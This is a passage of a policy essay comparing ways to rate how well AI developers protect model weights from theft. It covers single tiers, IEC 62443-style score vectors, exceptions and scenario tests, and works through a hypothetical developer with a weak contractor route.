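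Another option is to score each kind of attack separately. IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the control systems of factories and power plants, does something close to this. It gives each part of a plant a row of seven scores, called a security level vector, instead of one grade. The scores cover:

- identifying and authenticating users
- controlling what users can do
- system integrity
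- confidentiality of data
- restricted data flow
- timely response to incidents
- availability of resources

Each runs from 0 to 4. The standard distinguishes the owner's target vector from the vector the installed system achieves, so the owner can see where the plant falls short.

The IEC's columns are kinds of defence. A version for model weights could instead score a developer from 1 to 5 on each of RAND's nine groups of attack methods. The main drawback is that these vectors of scores form only a partial order, as attackers' profiles do. A developer with a 4 for networks and a 2 for suppliers is neither above nor below one with a 2 and a 4. Nine columns of five levels also allow almost two million different vectors, and a board or a minister can't easily set one as a goal.

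Vectors don't remove the ranking of attackers either. The IEC defines each score by the attacker it should stop, from someone who breaks a rule by accident to a highly motivated attacker with extended resources, so the standard ranks attackers once in each of its seven columns. This is still an improvement, because a high score in one column no longer implies a high score in the rest.

A policy can also keep the single tier and add exceptions. DeepMind's Security Level 2+ adds protection to fix a gap RAND had pointed out, that SL2 leaves out insiders, while Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders removed protection. Exceptions are easy to write and understand, but each one covers only a problem that somebody has already noticed, and a long list of them becomes a vector that is harder to read. It can also be hard to compare two companies that both say "SL3 with exceptions".

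The last alternative is to test the system against scenarios that combine strengths from different tiers, such as an employee whom a state has recruited and equipped with a secret exploit. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to hire outside teams to simulate insider threats and compromised software suppliers. DeepMind's examples for Security Level 2+ include simulated attacks by "advanced persistent threat" groups. Analysts mostly use that term for state-backed hackers, so DeepMind would be testing against stronger attackers than those the level is named for.

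Tests like these are expensive, and good testers are scarce. Testers also need permission from everyone whose systems they touch, which a supplier may refuse. A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an open route through one of its suppliers, and its testers would find such a route 70 percent of the time. After a clean test, the chance that the route exists is still 23 percent.

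### One developer, described five ways

Suppose a developer's servers, logins and buildings all meet SL4. A contractor maintains the developer's testing software and holds a permanent key to a storage account. Some months ago, an engineer put a recent copy of the weights in that account for a test, then forgot about it. The contractor last filled in a security questionnaire two years ago.

Under RAND's rules this developer is at SL2 at best, because SL3 requires supplier security to match the developer's own. Its security team, which looks after the network, might sincerely call it SL4. Neither label shows that most of the defences are good but the contractor's are weaker.

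| Description | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One tier, set by the weakest part | Something is far below SL4 | Which part, and how strong the rest is |
| List of methods and resources | A cheap operation could succeed, if the list includes a supplier's login | The same weakness, if the list mentions only employees' logins |
| Score for each attack category | Suppliers score 2 and most other categories score 4 | That the weak category leads round the strong ones |
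| One tier with exceptions | "SL4, except through suppliers" | How serious the exception is, and any gap that nobody thought of |
| Scenario that crosses tiers | The contractor's key opens a copy of the weights | Every route the testers didn't try |

On the nine-column vector, the developer might score 4 in six categories, 3 for attacks specific to AI and for human intelligence, and 2 for supply chains. The average, about 3.6, hides the supply-chain score, which is the only one that matters against a thief with the contractor's key. A vector also shows a weakness only if it has a column for it. The developer could give itself a 4 in all seven of the IEC's own columns, because none of them covers suppliers, which the IEC deals with elsewhere in its standards.

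The first four descriptions also depend on what the developer already knows. Nobody on the security team knew about the forgotten copy, so no score or exception would mention it, and a supplier score of 2 might look tolerable for a contractor that seemed to handle only test software. The scenario test could find the copy. If the testers played a contractor's employee with a secret exploit supplied by a state, they would probably never use the exploit, because the key would be enough. The developer would learn that a far weaker attacker than the one the testers played could use the same route.

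The EU code's register of every place that holds the weights might also have revealed the copy, and much more cheaply, if it relied on scans of storage accounts rather than on engineers reporting their own copies. Such a register doesn't depend on any view about attackers.

If the developer could use only two of these descriptions, the category scores and a test of the lowest-scoring category would probably be the best pair. The scores take little effort to produce and show testers where to start, and the test shows whether an attacker could reach the weights through the weakest category. A list of attack methods would be more useful to a developer writing a contract with a supplier, because it states what the supplier has to withstand in terms that a lawyer and an engineer can both check.

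### What a single scale does well

The first argument for one scale is that it helps companies coordinate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic and DeepMind define their highest capability thresholds differently, yet both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, and both say this will work only if the whole industry does the same. One scale lets them express that shared goal as a single level. It would be much harder for rival companies to agree on nine scores, and harder still for a regulator to tell which of two companies had done more. If the scores were unrelated and never tied, one company would score higher than the other on all nine in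 only one pair in 256.

The third draft of the EU code, from March 2025, asked for at least the equivalent of RAND's SL3. The final version lets each developer define its own security goal. A developer can therefore include its suppliers or a hostile state among the attackers it names, but without a common scale, two developers can both comply while defending against quite different threats.

Defences also fit on one scale better than attackers do. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company that reaches SL4 has built everything in SL3, regardless of who attacks it or how insiders rank against crime syndicates. The company's spending also rises in steps from level to level. A developer can use this order to decide what to build next and how early to start, which matters most for isolated networks and special hardware that take years to build.

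The single number also gives good incentives if the weakest part sets it. Our imagined developer would stay at SL2 until it dealt with the contractor, however much it spent on its network. An average of separate scores would reward it for strengthening its strongest parts. Anthropic similarly describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and aims to achieve a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027.

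RAND can also fairly reply that it never claimed much of what critics attack, since it presented its scale as a simplification for readers to adapt. Google DeepMind quotes RAND's warning that the lists of controls should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them.

These are strong arguments for a scale of defences but much weaker ones for naming actors. A company could say it had reached SL3 and describe the means SL3 should withstand, without promising anything about criminals. The public would find this less clear, since "organised crime" is easier to grasp than ten people and $1 million. But the company would avoid the third step of the failed inference, and it would not have to revise its promise each time a gang acquired something new.

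The coordination argument also depends on someone checking the stated levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published on Substack, welcomes the move to Security Level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. DeepMind also allows itself to accept less than the recommended level if similar models are already available with weaker security. If several companies did the same, the least careful one could set the level for all of them while each still followed its own policy. A regulator that adopts a single scale would therefore need outside assessors who apply the weakest-part rule to suppliers as well as to the developer's own systems.
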